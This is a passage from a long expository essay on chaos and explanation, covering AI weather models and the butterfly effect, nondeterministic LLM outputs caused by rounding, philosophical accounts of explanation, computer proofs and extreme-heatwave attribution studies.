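Conventional weather models solve the equations for moving air. Since around 2022, neural networks trained on about 40 years of reconstructed past weather have matched or beaten these models on many measures. The networks take the state of the atmosphere and predict its state usually 6 to 24 hours later, then use that prediction as the input for the next one.

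In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) started the AI weather model Pangu-Weather from slightly different states. The differences grew slowly, with no sign of a butterfly effect. In their 2026 study, they ran six AI models from five starting states whose differences they had reduced to 0.1 percent of the usual uncertainty. In a conventional model fine enough to represent storms, such differences grow quickly around thunderclouds and then spread. None of the AI models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor.

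Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to coarse-graining in the training data, which leaves out small, fast motions. They tested this on a set of equations, also by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design on data with different amounts of detail. In networks trained on the full detail, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the equations. The network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, had no butterfly effect, and its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate. It had learned the average influence of the fast variables without their fast-growing errors.

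Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps has error growth closer to that of a physical model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Part of this loss may simply come from the one-hour version feeding its errors back into itself 24 times as often. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also caution that its fast error growth may not be the real butterfly effect.

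These networks are still chaotic, because their errors grow exponentially. But they lack the fast error growth at small scales, so they can't be used to test whether that growth limits forecasts of the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim tested GraphCast, another AI weather model, on 732 starting times in 2020. They adjusted each starting state to make the forecast better fit the weather that followed. This cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average. In 61 cases run with higher numerical precision and a longer period of adjustment, the forecasts kept some detectable skill for 33 days. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for longer than two weeks.

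The experiment relies on hindsight, though, which makes a chaotic system easier to match. In the logistic map, the later digits of the starting value determine the later steps, so someone who already knows those steps can choose digits to match them. Vonich and Hakim likewise found that longer periods required ever finer adjustments. GraphCast's ability to follow a month of real weather suggests that it represents large patterns well. But some of the adjustments must have compensated for GraphCast's own errors, because the same starting states reduced the error after four days by 62 percent in GraphCast and only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather. Nobody yet knows how to find such states before the weather happens.

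### Ensembles and typical behavior

Forecasters deal with uncertainty about the starting state by running a model many times from slightly different states, a method called *ensemble forecasting*. They often vary uncertain parts of the model too. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts uses 50 runs. If 15 of them bring rain to a town on Thursday, the simplest forecast is a 30 percent chance of rain. According to *Predictability and Chaos* (2003), ensembles already gave economically valuable information well into the second week of a forecast.

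If the runs in an ensemble spread apart too slowly, the forecast probabilities will be overconfident. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared 50-run ensembles from four AI models with the European Centre's conventional ensemble. All four spread realistically across distances of thousands of kilometers. At about 400 kilometers, one model, NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth of the conventional ensemble's spread and didn't catch up. The other three began with about as much spread as that scale allows, so their spread had little room to grow. The comparison covers a single five-day period in June 2021.

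The runs of an ensemble forecast eventually differ as much as randomly chosen days from the same season. The forecast for a particular day is then useless, but the range and average of the runs still describe the season's typical weather. Lorenz (1975) distinguished a kind of climate prediction that remains meaningful even when the climate is defined by states over an infinite time span.

The logistic map shows why typical behavior can be predicted even when individual runs can't. Take a thousand starting values between 0.200 and 0.201. After 20 steps they are scattered over the whole range, and about a third of them are below 0.25. Each value is the squared sine of an angle, which is below 0.25 when the angle is in the first or last sixth of a half-turn. The angle doubles at each step, and repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly. This stretching makes each run unpredictable, but it also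 spreads the runs in fixed proportions that hardly depend on the starting values.

Some runs are exceptions, such as one that starts at exactly 0.75 and stays there forever. The proportions also depend on the rule. Replacing the 4 with 2 makes every run that starts strictly between 0 and 1 settle at 0.5. Someone can therefore predict how changing the rule will change typical behavior without being able to predict individual long runs of the original map.

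### When one word changes the rest

When a language model's temperature is set to 0, it always picks the most probable next token instead of drawing at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt should always give the same text. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time.

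The 1,000 outputs included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Rounding can change a language model's output. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change in a total can reverse their ranking. The model then uses the new token to calculate every later one.

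When the order of additions no longer depended on the number of requests, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34 percent with other software.

Numerical precision makes a large difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics problems under varying computing conditions. In a 16-bit number format, which keeps fewer than three significant digits, over 90 percent of the answers diverged at some point. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, only 2.2 percent did, usually late in the text. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and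 colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Across six models and three sets of test questions, the two formats gave different texts for 49 to 100 percent of prompts. Recalculating the final step in 32 bits whenever the leading tokens were nearly tied raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of chip.

### Whether diverging text is chaos

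Generated text is sensitive to tiny differences, but it doesn't fit the technical definition of chaos well. The Lyapunov exponent describes how fast arbitrarily small differences grow on average. Text consists of separate tokens, so two different texts differ by at least one whole token. Most rounding errors don't change which token is chosen, so they don't affect the text, as in the first 102 tokens about Feynman. A rounding error matters only at the occasional point where it changes the choice. In the logistic map, by contrast, nearly every error eventually grows to full size.

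The numbers inside the network vary almost continuously, so the definition of chaos may fit them better. *Chaos in reason* (2026) treats the changes in these numbers from one token to the next as a dynamical system, and compares how the network amplifies small differences with the stretching and folding in classical chaotic systems. This comparison doesn't establish that language models are chaotic in general. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes three regimes for rounding errors, and only one is chaotic. In another, the errors vanish, and in the third, real differences between inputs outweigh them.

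Outputs can also diverge in wording but agree in content. Queens is part of New York City, so both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct. Predicting whether the model will get the birthplace right requires far less precision than predicting its exact text.

Nobody can measure every movement of the air in a weather system, but engineers can replay a language model's run exactly by using the same weights, prompt and order of arithmetic operations. Sensitivity to rounding therefore doesn't prevent them from examining how the model produced a particular text.

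Chaos limits long-range predictions of particular outcomes when the starting state is known only imperfectly, but it doesn't prevent people from understanding the mechanism. In the logistic map, the doubling of the angle explains both why a forecast from a measured start fails and why about a third of the values are below 0.25.

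## Whether an explanation must be shorter than what it explains

Premise 2, that an explanation of a behavior must be shorter than a simulation of it, is a philosophical claim, and philosophers of science have debated related claims since the 1940s. Several of their theories seem to support the premise, but they differ on what has to be short, and it is not simply the computation in any of them.

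### Explaining as predicting

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed a model of explanation that shaped most later discussion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*. As Philip Kitcher summarizes it in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion describes the phenomenon and whose premises include at least one law of nature. For example, a balloon expanded because gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and someone heated this one at constant pressure. Hempel held that such an argument shows the event was to be expected. The same argument would have predicted the expansion if someone had made it beforehand, so on this model explanation and prediction differ only in timing and use.

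This seems to help premise 2, because a system nobody can predict would then be one nobody can explain. But Hempel set no limit on the length of the argument. In rule 30, the table of eight colors serves as the law and the starting row as the circumstances. The color of a cell after a million steps follows from them in about a trillion small deductions. The deduction may take too long to be a useful forecast, but it has the form Hempel asked for.

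We can also predict an outcome without explaining it, or explain one we could not have predicted. Henry Kyburg imagined someone casting a spell on a spoonful of salt. All salt under a spell dissolves in water, so we can correctly predict that this salt will dissolve, but the spell has nothing to do with it. Michael Scriven's example of the opposite case was paresis, a form of brain damage that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew of the infection would have predicted that this patient would not.

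### Explaining as compressing

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent laws people have to accept without a further reason. For example, separate laws relate a gas's pressure to its volume, its volume to its temperature, and its rate of diffusion to its density. All of them follow from the mechanics of molecules, so someone who accepts the mechanics no longer has to take the others as brute facts.

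Kitcher judged systems of knowledge by counting their patterns of argument. A pattern is a template for a derivation that can be used for different cases. The best system derives the most conclusions from the fewest patterns, and the patterns must be strict, since a loose enough template would fit anything. Any single derivation can be as long as it needs to be. Every run of rule 30 follows one strict pattern, which is to take a row, apply the rule table and repeat, so Kitcher's count gives no reason to reject a simulation as an explanation.

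Gregory Chaitin, one of the mathematicians who developed the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, summed up the idea in the slogan "comprehension is compression." He treats a scientific theory as a program that calculates the observations. The theory is good if the program is much shorter than the data, and it explains nothing if the program is as long as the data. His measure, like Kolmogorov complexity, ignores running time. A dozen lines of code can generate any number of rows of rule 30, so by Chaitin's standard people already comprehend rule 30 about as well as they could comprehend anything. The slogan therefore counts against the claim that irreducible systems have no explanation.

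Economy can also make things harder to understand. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the example of systems of logic that use a single connective, the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". "Not A" becomes "not both A and A", and longer combinations express "and" and "or". Such a system has fewer basic elements than ordinary logic, but people find it much harder to follow.

Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, avoids this problem by requiring compression in the mind of a particular person. On his definition, one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that the first can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter mental representation. His example is a student who memorized an entire logic proof before an exam and would have been stuck if he had forgotten one line in the middle. An experienced logician remembers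 only the main ideas and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the proof from those.

Wilkenfeld measures length by adding the length of a hypothesis to the length of the data when described using that hypothesis. For example, a million binary digits might alternate between 0 and 1 except in ten places. The hypothesis "they alternate, starting with 0" takes one line, and each exception takes about 20 bits to locate, so the total is a few hundred bits instead of a million.

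This account comes closest to supporting premise 2, because it requires a person to unpack the representation as well as hold it. Someone who knows the table for rule 30 can work out seven rows on paper but not the millionth. A computer helps only partly. Wilkenfeld grants that a scientist whose computer has frozen may still understand a theory, since she knows what sort of result to expect and how to set up the calculation. But a person who knows only which button starts a prediction program understands very little.

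Wilkenfeld's definition only ranks people by how well they understand something, and sets no minimum amount of compression for an explanation. His six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long, although she has compressed nothing. His wife, who has sat through such meetings, understands it better. *Compressing Graphs* later combined his idea with the view that understanding is grasping how things connect. It treats what a person understands as a network of connections that the person can compress.

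### Explaining by answering what-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward gave an account in which length plays no part. In his view, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if someone had changed one of the factors behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation* gives a rough condition of this sort for a case involving chance. Someone puts a radioactive source near a device that will kill a cat if an atom decays, an atom decays, and the cat dies. Introducing the source explains the death if three things hold:

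1. Both events happened.
2. The cat would not have died without the source.
3. The source has some chance of killing a cat on other occasions when someone introduces it.

Nobody could have predicted the death with confidence, and the explanation takes one sentence.

Some what-if questions about Rule 30 can be answered without predicting the pattern. At each step, a cell takes either its left neighbor's color or the opposite, depending only on its own color and its right neighbor's, so reversing the left neighbor always reverses the result. The starting cell exactly n places to the left of a given cell can influence it after n steps only through a chain of left neighbors, so reversing that starting cell always reverses the given cell's color at step n. For example, with a single black cell at the start, the center cell is white at step 2, and adding a black starting cell two places to its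 left makes it black.

A person who doesn't know what color a cell in rule 30 will have after a million steps can still say, without any simulation, that reversing the color of the starting cell a million places to its left would give it the other color. Most what-if questions about rule 30 have no such known answer, so one has to run the rule twice, with and without the change, and compare the results.

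### Weak emergence

Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* treats a simulation as an explanation in itself. People can derive a weakly emergent property only by simulation. The derivation is long because it repeats every local interaction in order, but it still explains the whole by its parts. His later paper *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* describes this as "crawling the causal web" and calls such explanations incompressible.

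Bedau's main example is the R pentomino, a group of five live cells in the Game of Life. It grows into a large, constantly changing mess that throws off gliders. The growth stops after 1,103 steps, but nobody could tell by looking at the five cells whether it would ever stop. Bedau argues that the only way to find out is to run the pattern, and that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the same steps.

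Bedau connects this to Chaitin's work and says that the outcome is, roughly, random relative to the parts. That confuses program length with running time. The rule, the five cells and the number 1,103 make a very short program for the final pattern, so the pattern is far from random in Chaitin's sense, though it may have no fast derivation.

Bedau's account has weak points besides Tabatabaei Ghomi's dilemma about exact and approximate prediction. It requires that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proven for the Game of Life patterns he discusses. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Jessica Wilson's objection that a definition based on what people can derive describes the limits of knowledge, not a feature of the world.

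Bedau partly accepts this. If a disorderly group of cells in the Game of Life happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, their only explanation is the history of every cell involved, and he agrees that talk of emergence here reflects only the difficulty of following that history. A glider gun, which emits gliders at regular intervals forever, could produce six identical gliders, and the cell-by-cell history would explain these as well. But that history omits the fact that the gun would have produced the same stream if something had destroyed the first six gliders, and that any other gun of the same type would have produced it too.

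He makes the same point about a transit strike that causes a traffic jam and makes a whole office late. A list of every car that blocked each employee would be accurate, but it would hide the fact that the employees would have been late even behind different cars, because the strike had pushed traffic above a critical density.

The short explanation is therefore better because it covers more cases, and its brevity is a by-product. The accidental gliders have only the long explanation.

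### Whether simulating is explaining

Scientists who build simulations disagree about how much a successful run explains. Joshua Epstein, who builds computer models of societies, holds that nobody has explained a social pattern until they can produce it in a simulation from the behavior of individuals. He adds that producing it isn't enough, because different rules of behavior can produce the same pattern.

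Linguists recently had a similar dispute over language models. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that these models are theories of language and that their success refutes the tradition founded by Noam Chomsky, which explains grammar by abstract rules in the mind. The *Italian Journal of Linguistics* published a series of replies. *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling* (Chesi, 2025) reports that nearly all the contributors agree that simulation is not explanation. They object that the models' workings are mostly unintelligible and that the models' designs ignore basic facts about grammar.

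Chesi has some sympathy for the other side. He notes that linguists invoke "genuine explanation" without saying how to measure it, and he proposes the size of a theory as the measure. Chomsky had compared two small grammars with equally many rules and symbols:

- Grammar 1: X → Y W B, and X → Y W
- Grammar 2: X → B W Y, and X → Y W

Chomsky said that only the first grammar explains why B is optional, like "in the library" in "they read books in the library", and took this to show that a grammar's size doesn't matter. Chesi replies that the first grammar can be shortened to X → Y W (B), while the second has no repetition to remove. Measuring length after removing repetition favors the grammar Chomsky preferred.

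The linguists' conclusion has little bearing on Bedau because they use "simulation" in a different sense. A language model imitates what speakers produce, and nobody claims that it works through the steps in a speaker's brain. Bedau's simulations apply the system's own rule to its own starting state. Running a language model is a simulation in his sense, but of the model's behavior rather than a human speaker's.

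Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that understanding a process is partly the ability to follow its steps in one's head. People feel that they understand an automaton that produces stripes because they can imagine the rule repeating. With rule 110 they lose track and turn to a computer, and the feeling fades. Zwirn considers this a difference of degree, and thinks a being that could imagine thousands of steps at once would find fewer things mysterious. On his view, as on Wilkenfeld's, the required length of an explanation depends on the person.

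### Hard cases

Computer proofs show the difference between length and understanding more clearly than automata do. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries with a common border match. The plan of the proof is short. If some maps needed a fifth color, one of them would have the fewest countries. That map couldn't contain a country with only three neighbors, because one could merge that country into a neighbor, color the smaller map with four colors, then restore the country in a color its neighbors don't use. Appel and Haken compiled a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries, at least one of which would have to appear in such a map, and used over a thousand hours of computer time to show that none of them can.

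A person can hold the plan of the four-color proof in their head but not its list of cases, so on Wilkenfeld's account mathematicians partly understand the result. That fits the common complaint that the proof shows that four colors are enough without making clear why. Woodward's account is harder to apply, because mathematical facts have no causes that could be changed.

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that one can color the numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no triple is all one color, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The computation took two days on 800 processors, and the proof fills 200 terabytes.

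The text of the proof is long, but the program that generated it, together with a statement of the problem, is a far shorter description, so the proof has low Kolmogorov complexity. By Chaitin's standard, this makes it highly comprehensible. But nobody claims to know what is special about 7,825, so a short program is evidently not enough for understanding.

Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the steps that matter for trusting its result. It is essentially opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. Opacity depends on who or what is examining the process. A 200-terabyte proof is essentially opaque to any human reader, but a simple program can check every line of it.

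In 2016 the cryptographer Jens Groth published a method for producing a certificate of under 200 bytes that a computation was done correctly, however long the computation was. Someone who had run rule 30 for a million steps could attach such a certificate to the claim that a certain cell is black, and anyone else could check it in a fraction of a second. Producing the certificate takes more work than the run itself, and the guarantee rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The certificate is shorter than the simulation and faster to check than the simulation is to run. It gives excellent reason to believe that the cell is black, but it doesn't explain why.

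Hempel would not have counted an oracle's forecasts as explanations, even if they were always correct, because the oracle doesn't derive them from laws. Wilkenfeld's remark about the button applies to anyone who relies on such an oracle. The case becomes harder if the oracle also answers questions about what would happen under other conditions. Its user can then get the answer to any what-if question, one at a time, but has no general statement of how the factors affect the outcome. A researcher with a simulation is in much the same position but can also inspect the intermediate steps. Both could collect answers and look for a pattern, and on Woodward's account that pattern would be the explanation.

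Evolutionary theory presents the opposite problem because it mostly explains without predicting. Scriven used it in 1959 against Hempel's equation of explanation with prediction, which fits it badly. Natural selection explains why many birds on islands without predators lost the ability to fly, though no biologist could have predicted which species would do so or when. The theory does allow some predictions. In 2004 paleontologists found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins, after choosing Arctic rocks of the age in which they expected such an animal. Woodward's account easily accommodates explanation without prediction, since flight would probably have survived if the islands had had predators. Friedman's and Kitcher's accounts can accommodate it too, because a few principles cover millions of species.

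### Measures of simplicity for neural networks

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have to choose between these standards in practice. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) start from a case in which two teams examined the same network and published apparently valid but contradictory explanations. To help decide such cases, they draw a list of explanatory virtues from the philosophy of science. They require an explanation in this field to be testable and to trace causes step by step through the network. Among explanations that pass, they give the most weight to simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to adjust after the fact to fit any observation.

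The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the number of things it refers to, the length of its description, or its Kolmogorov complexity. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, one common technique breaks a network's internal activity into features, and researchers often call the result simple if few features are active at a time. This count leaves out the size of the full list of features, which description length includes.

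None of the three measures running time. Running time is a factor only in compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a guarantee about a network's accuracy, where guarantees that take less computation to check count as better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use simplicity to choose between valid explanations, so a long explanation can still be valid.

### Five kinds of explanation

The cases above fall into five kinds, and each needs something different to be short.

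- *Reproducing the outcome* means working through a system's steps until the outcome appears, as Bedau does with the R pentomino. Nothing has to be shorter than anything else.
- *Answering what-if questions* means saying how the outcome would have differed if some factor had been different. Nothing has to be shorter if one is willing to run the system again for each question. Answering without a new run requires a shortcut to the difference, but not to the outcome.
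- *Giving the typical pattern* means describing what systems of a certain type usually do, as with the traffic jam. The description has to be much shorter than a list of the cases, and it usually achieves this by being less exact. The economist Friedrich Hayek called a similar kind of account an explanation of the principle.
- *Naming the objective* means accounting for a system's behavior by the objective that the behavior serves. The statement of that objective has to be short enough for a person to grasp, and reasoning from it has to take less work than running the system.
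- *Certifying a property* means establishing that a system will, or will not, behave in a certain way. Checking the certificate has to take less work than simulating every case it covers. The certificate can be too long for anyone to read.

Premise 2 is therefore false for reproducing an outcome, and false for what-if questions when people can feasibly run the system again. Where it is true, what must be short is sometimes a text and sometimes a computation that answers a question other than what the exact state will be. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut only to the exact state. To conclude that no explanation exists, one would also have to show that there is no shortcut to the pattern, the objective or the certified property.

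## Explaining single outcomes: extreme weather attribution

In the field of *extreme event attribution*, climate scientists explain single heatwaves by asking what would have happened without human influence. Such what-if questions are easiest to answer about a system that people can run again, which is impossible with the weather.

### From one heatwave to the risk of heatwaves

Scientists long thought it impossible to link any individual weather event to climate change, because almost any event might have happened anyway. According to the review article *Attribution of weather and climate events*, this changed when the physicist Myles Allen described how to assess whether an outside influence had altered an event's likelihood, and by how much. Allen had a practical use in mind, and asked in *Liability for climate change* (2003) whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging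 the climate.

The first application was to the European summer of 2003. Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, chose a threshold for average summer temperature across a large part of the continent. Only 2003 had exceeded it since records began in 1851. They estimated with more than 90 percent confidence that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer. Their best estimate was a fourfold increase, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change*.

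A passage in Inkstain's *European Heat Wave* (2004) calls it "an ill-posed question" whether human influence caused the heatwave in a simple deterministic sense, since chance could have produced almost any such event in an unaltered climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, 2007) similarly wrote that individual extreme events cannot be attributed to outside influences, but that a change in their probability might be.

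Epidemiologists reason about smoking in the same way. They cannot prove that a particular smoker would have stayed healthy without cigarettes, but they can determine how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer by comparing its rates in smokers and non-smokers.

### The 2021 heatwave, step by step

In late June 2021 the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. Heat killed an estimated 619 people in the province. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied the event in five steps:

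1. Define the event. They averaged the daily maximum temperature over a rectangle that contains Portland, Seattle and Vancouver, and took the highest value of each year. In 2021 this was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.
2. Estimate p₁, the probability that a year in today's climate brings at least that much heat. They fitted a standard formula for yearly extremes to the weather record and let the whole curve shift upward as the world warms.
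3. Estimate p₀, the same probability in a climate without human influence. They shifted the curve back to a world 1.2 °C cooler, like that of the late 19th century.
4. Repeat the comparison in climate models, using only those that reproduce the region's seasons, its pattern of hot and cool places, and the spread of its yearly extremes. Twenty-one models passed.
5. Combine the results from the record and the models.

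Two numbers express the comparison:

probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

fraction of attributable risk = 1 − p₀ / p₁

If p₀ is 1 in 400 and p₁ is 1 in 100, the ratio is 4 and the fraction is 75 percent. Over a very long time, today's climate would produce four such heatwaves for every one in the cooler climate, so three of the four are extra.

For 2021, Philip and colleagues put p₁ at about 1 in 1,000 and the ratio at 150 or more, so p₀ is at most 1 in 150,000. They called the event virtually impossible without human-caused warming. They also estimated that it was about 2 °C hotter than an equally rare heatwave would have been in the late 19th century. Their best estimate, though with large uncertainty, was that heat like this would occur every 5 to 10 years with 2 °C of global warming.

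### Nearly necessary and far from sufficient

The same two probabilities can also answer a question about causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity* as the chance that an event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred. Under two assumptions they are:

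probability of necessity = 1 − p₀ / p₁

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)

One assumption is that the cause comes from outside the system, as greenhouse gas levels do when a modeler sets them. A falling barometer precedes rain, but forcing the needle down doesn't make it rain. The other assumption is that the cause never prevents the event, so any weather that would have produced the heatwave in the cooler climate would also have produced it in the warmer one. If the second assumption fails, the formulas give only lower limits.

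With p₁ = 1/1,000 and p₀ = 1/150,000, the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/150, or 0.993. The probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.999/0.9999933, or about 0.001.

These numbers are compatible because a heatwave like this needs more than a warm climate. In 2021 a strong high-pressure system settled over the region, the sun was near its yearly peak, the preceding months had been dry, and winds from the east warmed as they blew down the mountains. The climate was warmer in every recent year, but the other conditions rarely occurred together. Untreated syphilis is similarly necessary for paresis, but most people who have it never develop paresis.

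The two probabilities also depend on how extreme the event is. Imagine a town whose hottest day of the year used to average 30 °C and now averages 32 °C, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 °C in both climates:

| Hottest day reaches at least | p₀ | p₁ | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 31 °C | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
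| 36 °C | 0.0013 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The warming is the same in all three rows, but it is nearly a sufficient cause of an ordinary hot day and nearly a necessary cause of an extreme one.

A court deciding whether a defendant's act caused harm needs the probability of necessity. The usual civil standard, "more likely than not", requires that probability to be above one half, which means a probability ratio above 2. This threshold gives the "at least doubled" of 2004 a legal meaning. A planner who wants to know how often a warmer climate will bring such heat is better served by the probability of sufficiency, or simply by p₁.

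### Taking the weather pattern as given

A probability ratio describes a class of events, such as all years with a day above 39.7 °C in that rectangle. These events may have little in common except the temperature. Climate scientists such as Kevin Trenberth and Theodore Shepherd have therefore favored a *storyline approach*, which takes the weather pattern of the actual event as given and estimates how much hotter or wetter warming made the result. They favor it partly because models simulate the extra heat and moisture in the air more reliably than changes in the winds.

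The storyline approach avoids blaming or excusing climate change for an event based on how dissimilar events behave, but it cannot estimate how much more likely the event has become. It leaves out any effect of warming on how often the weather pattern occurs. In 2021 the temperatures were exceptional, but the pattern apparently was not. Philip and colleagues compared the air circulation on June 28 with that of earlier Junes and Julys and found that about 1 percent of those days were closely similar, which is typical for this kind of high-pressure system.

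### Rerunning the forecast

*Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (Leach, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) connects the two approaches. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had predicted the 2021 heatwave more than a week ahead, so its model could evidently simulate the event. Leach and colleagues reran the same forecasts after lowering the carbon dioxide in the model's air from 420 to 285 parts per million and subtracting the estimated effect of human-caused warming from the starting state of the ocean and sea ice.

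The starting date controls how much of the weather the experiment takes as given. A forecast that starts three days before the peak already contains the high-pressure system, so it works much like a storyline. One that starts eleven days before leaves the system partly free to vary, and one that starts on May 1 leaves it almost entirely free.

Because weather is chaotic, changing the ocean might put the forecast on a different path and remove the heatwave by accident. To guard against this, Leach and colleagues also ran a "future" version with the same changes in the opposite direction. The heatwave remained about as predictable in both versions, but it was hotter in the "future" version and cooler in the other.

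Across all starting dates, they estimated that human influence made the heatwave 1.3 °C hotter and 8 times more likely, with a range from 2 to 50. This is well below the figure from Philip and colleagues:

| Estimate | Probability ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Philip and colleagues, weather record and climate models | at least 150 | at least 0.993 |
| Leach and colleagues, all starting dates | 8 (2 to 50) | 0.88 (0.50 to 0.98) |
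| Leach and colleagues, forecasts from May 1 | 5 (2 to 9) | 0.80 (0.50 to 0.89) |

At the low end of the ranges, the heatwave was about as likely as not to have needed human influence. Leach and colleagues think their estimates may be too low, partly because they left the land surface unchanged. They used only one model, and they had to scale up its results because the air and land in a short forecast don't have time to adjust fully to a cooler ocean.

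The attribution study is a practical counterexample to premise 2. It took roughly 1,200 model runs, including the present-day ones, to explain a heatwave that a single run can simulate, and its result fits in a sentence.

Shapland, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast attribution reveals enhanced heat mortality from climate change in British Columbia*, used these forecasts to estimate deaths and attributed 11 to 15 percent of them to climate change, depending on how much of the weather pattern the forecast took as given. In the three-day forecasts for Vancouver, most present-day runs reached the death toll that their model calculated from the observed temperatures, but so did about one in three pre-industrial runs. Even if every present-day run had reached it, the probability of necessity would be 1 − 0.31, or 0.69. If more than half did, the probability of sufficiency is at least about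 0.27, compared with 0.001 in the earlier calculation. Given the high-pressure system, warming is therefore less necessary for the outcome than in the earlier calculation, but much closer to sufficient.

### How firm the numbers are

The estimates depend on how researchers define the event. Philip and colleagues chose their rectangle because many people live there, not because it was the hottest area, and used single-day heat, although longer hot spells may correlate better with deaths. At individual weather stations, the heat was a 1-in-300-year event near Seattle, 1-in-700 in Portland and 1-in-1,000 near Vancouver. The estimate changes much more if the event is defined as similar heat anywhere on land. The heat covered about 1.5 percent of the world's land, which leaves room for some 60 areas of that size, so a 1-in-1,000-year event should occur in one of them about every 15 years.

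A second difficulty is that the event broke the record by so much. Philip and colleagues tried three ways of fitting the curve:

- Fitted to the years before 2021, it has an upper limit of about 35.5 °C. The heatwave was then impossible, although it happened.
- Fitted to the same years but without any curve that rules out 39.7 °C, it makes the heatwave at best a 1-in-10,000-year event.
- Fitted to all years including 2021, it gives 1 in 1,000, with a lower bound of 1 in 100.

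They used the third, while granting that none was fully satisfactory. All three treat 2021 as an extreme draw from the same distribution as other years. If dry soil or some other feedback amplified the heat in a way that milder heatwaves never trigger, the past record is a poor basis for estimating its odds. Wen Lele (2026), in a *China Science Daily* article, mentions a 2025 comparison in which some methods gave the heatwave a return period of 1,000 years and others about 50. That difference matters a lot to a city deciding whether to build cooling centers, but less for the claim that warming was nearly necessary, which depends on the ratio of the event's probabilities with and without warming.

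Model error is harder to check, because nobody can observe a world without human influence on the climate. Climate models often divide the air into cells about 100 kilometers wide and represent stalled high-pressure systems poorly. A model can pass every test against past weather and still respond wrongly to greenhouse gases. A successful forecast of the event is better evidence, because it shows that the model can produce the event for roughly the right reasons, but it tests the model only under the actual climate.

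The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the field in July 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* reports that their committee has the most confidence in results about heat, cold and large-scale heavy rain, and the least where records are short or where events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes depend on small-scale motions. Wen reports that the committee wants researchers to combine several methods, follow common standards and state their uncertainty plainly. It also urged groups that publish within days of a disaster to submit their analyses regularly for peer review, which has become more pressing as lawsuits against fossil fuel companies cite such work.

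### Rerunning an AI model

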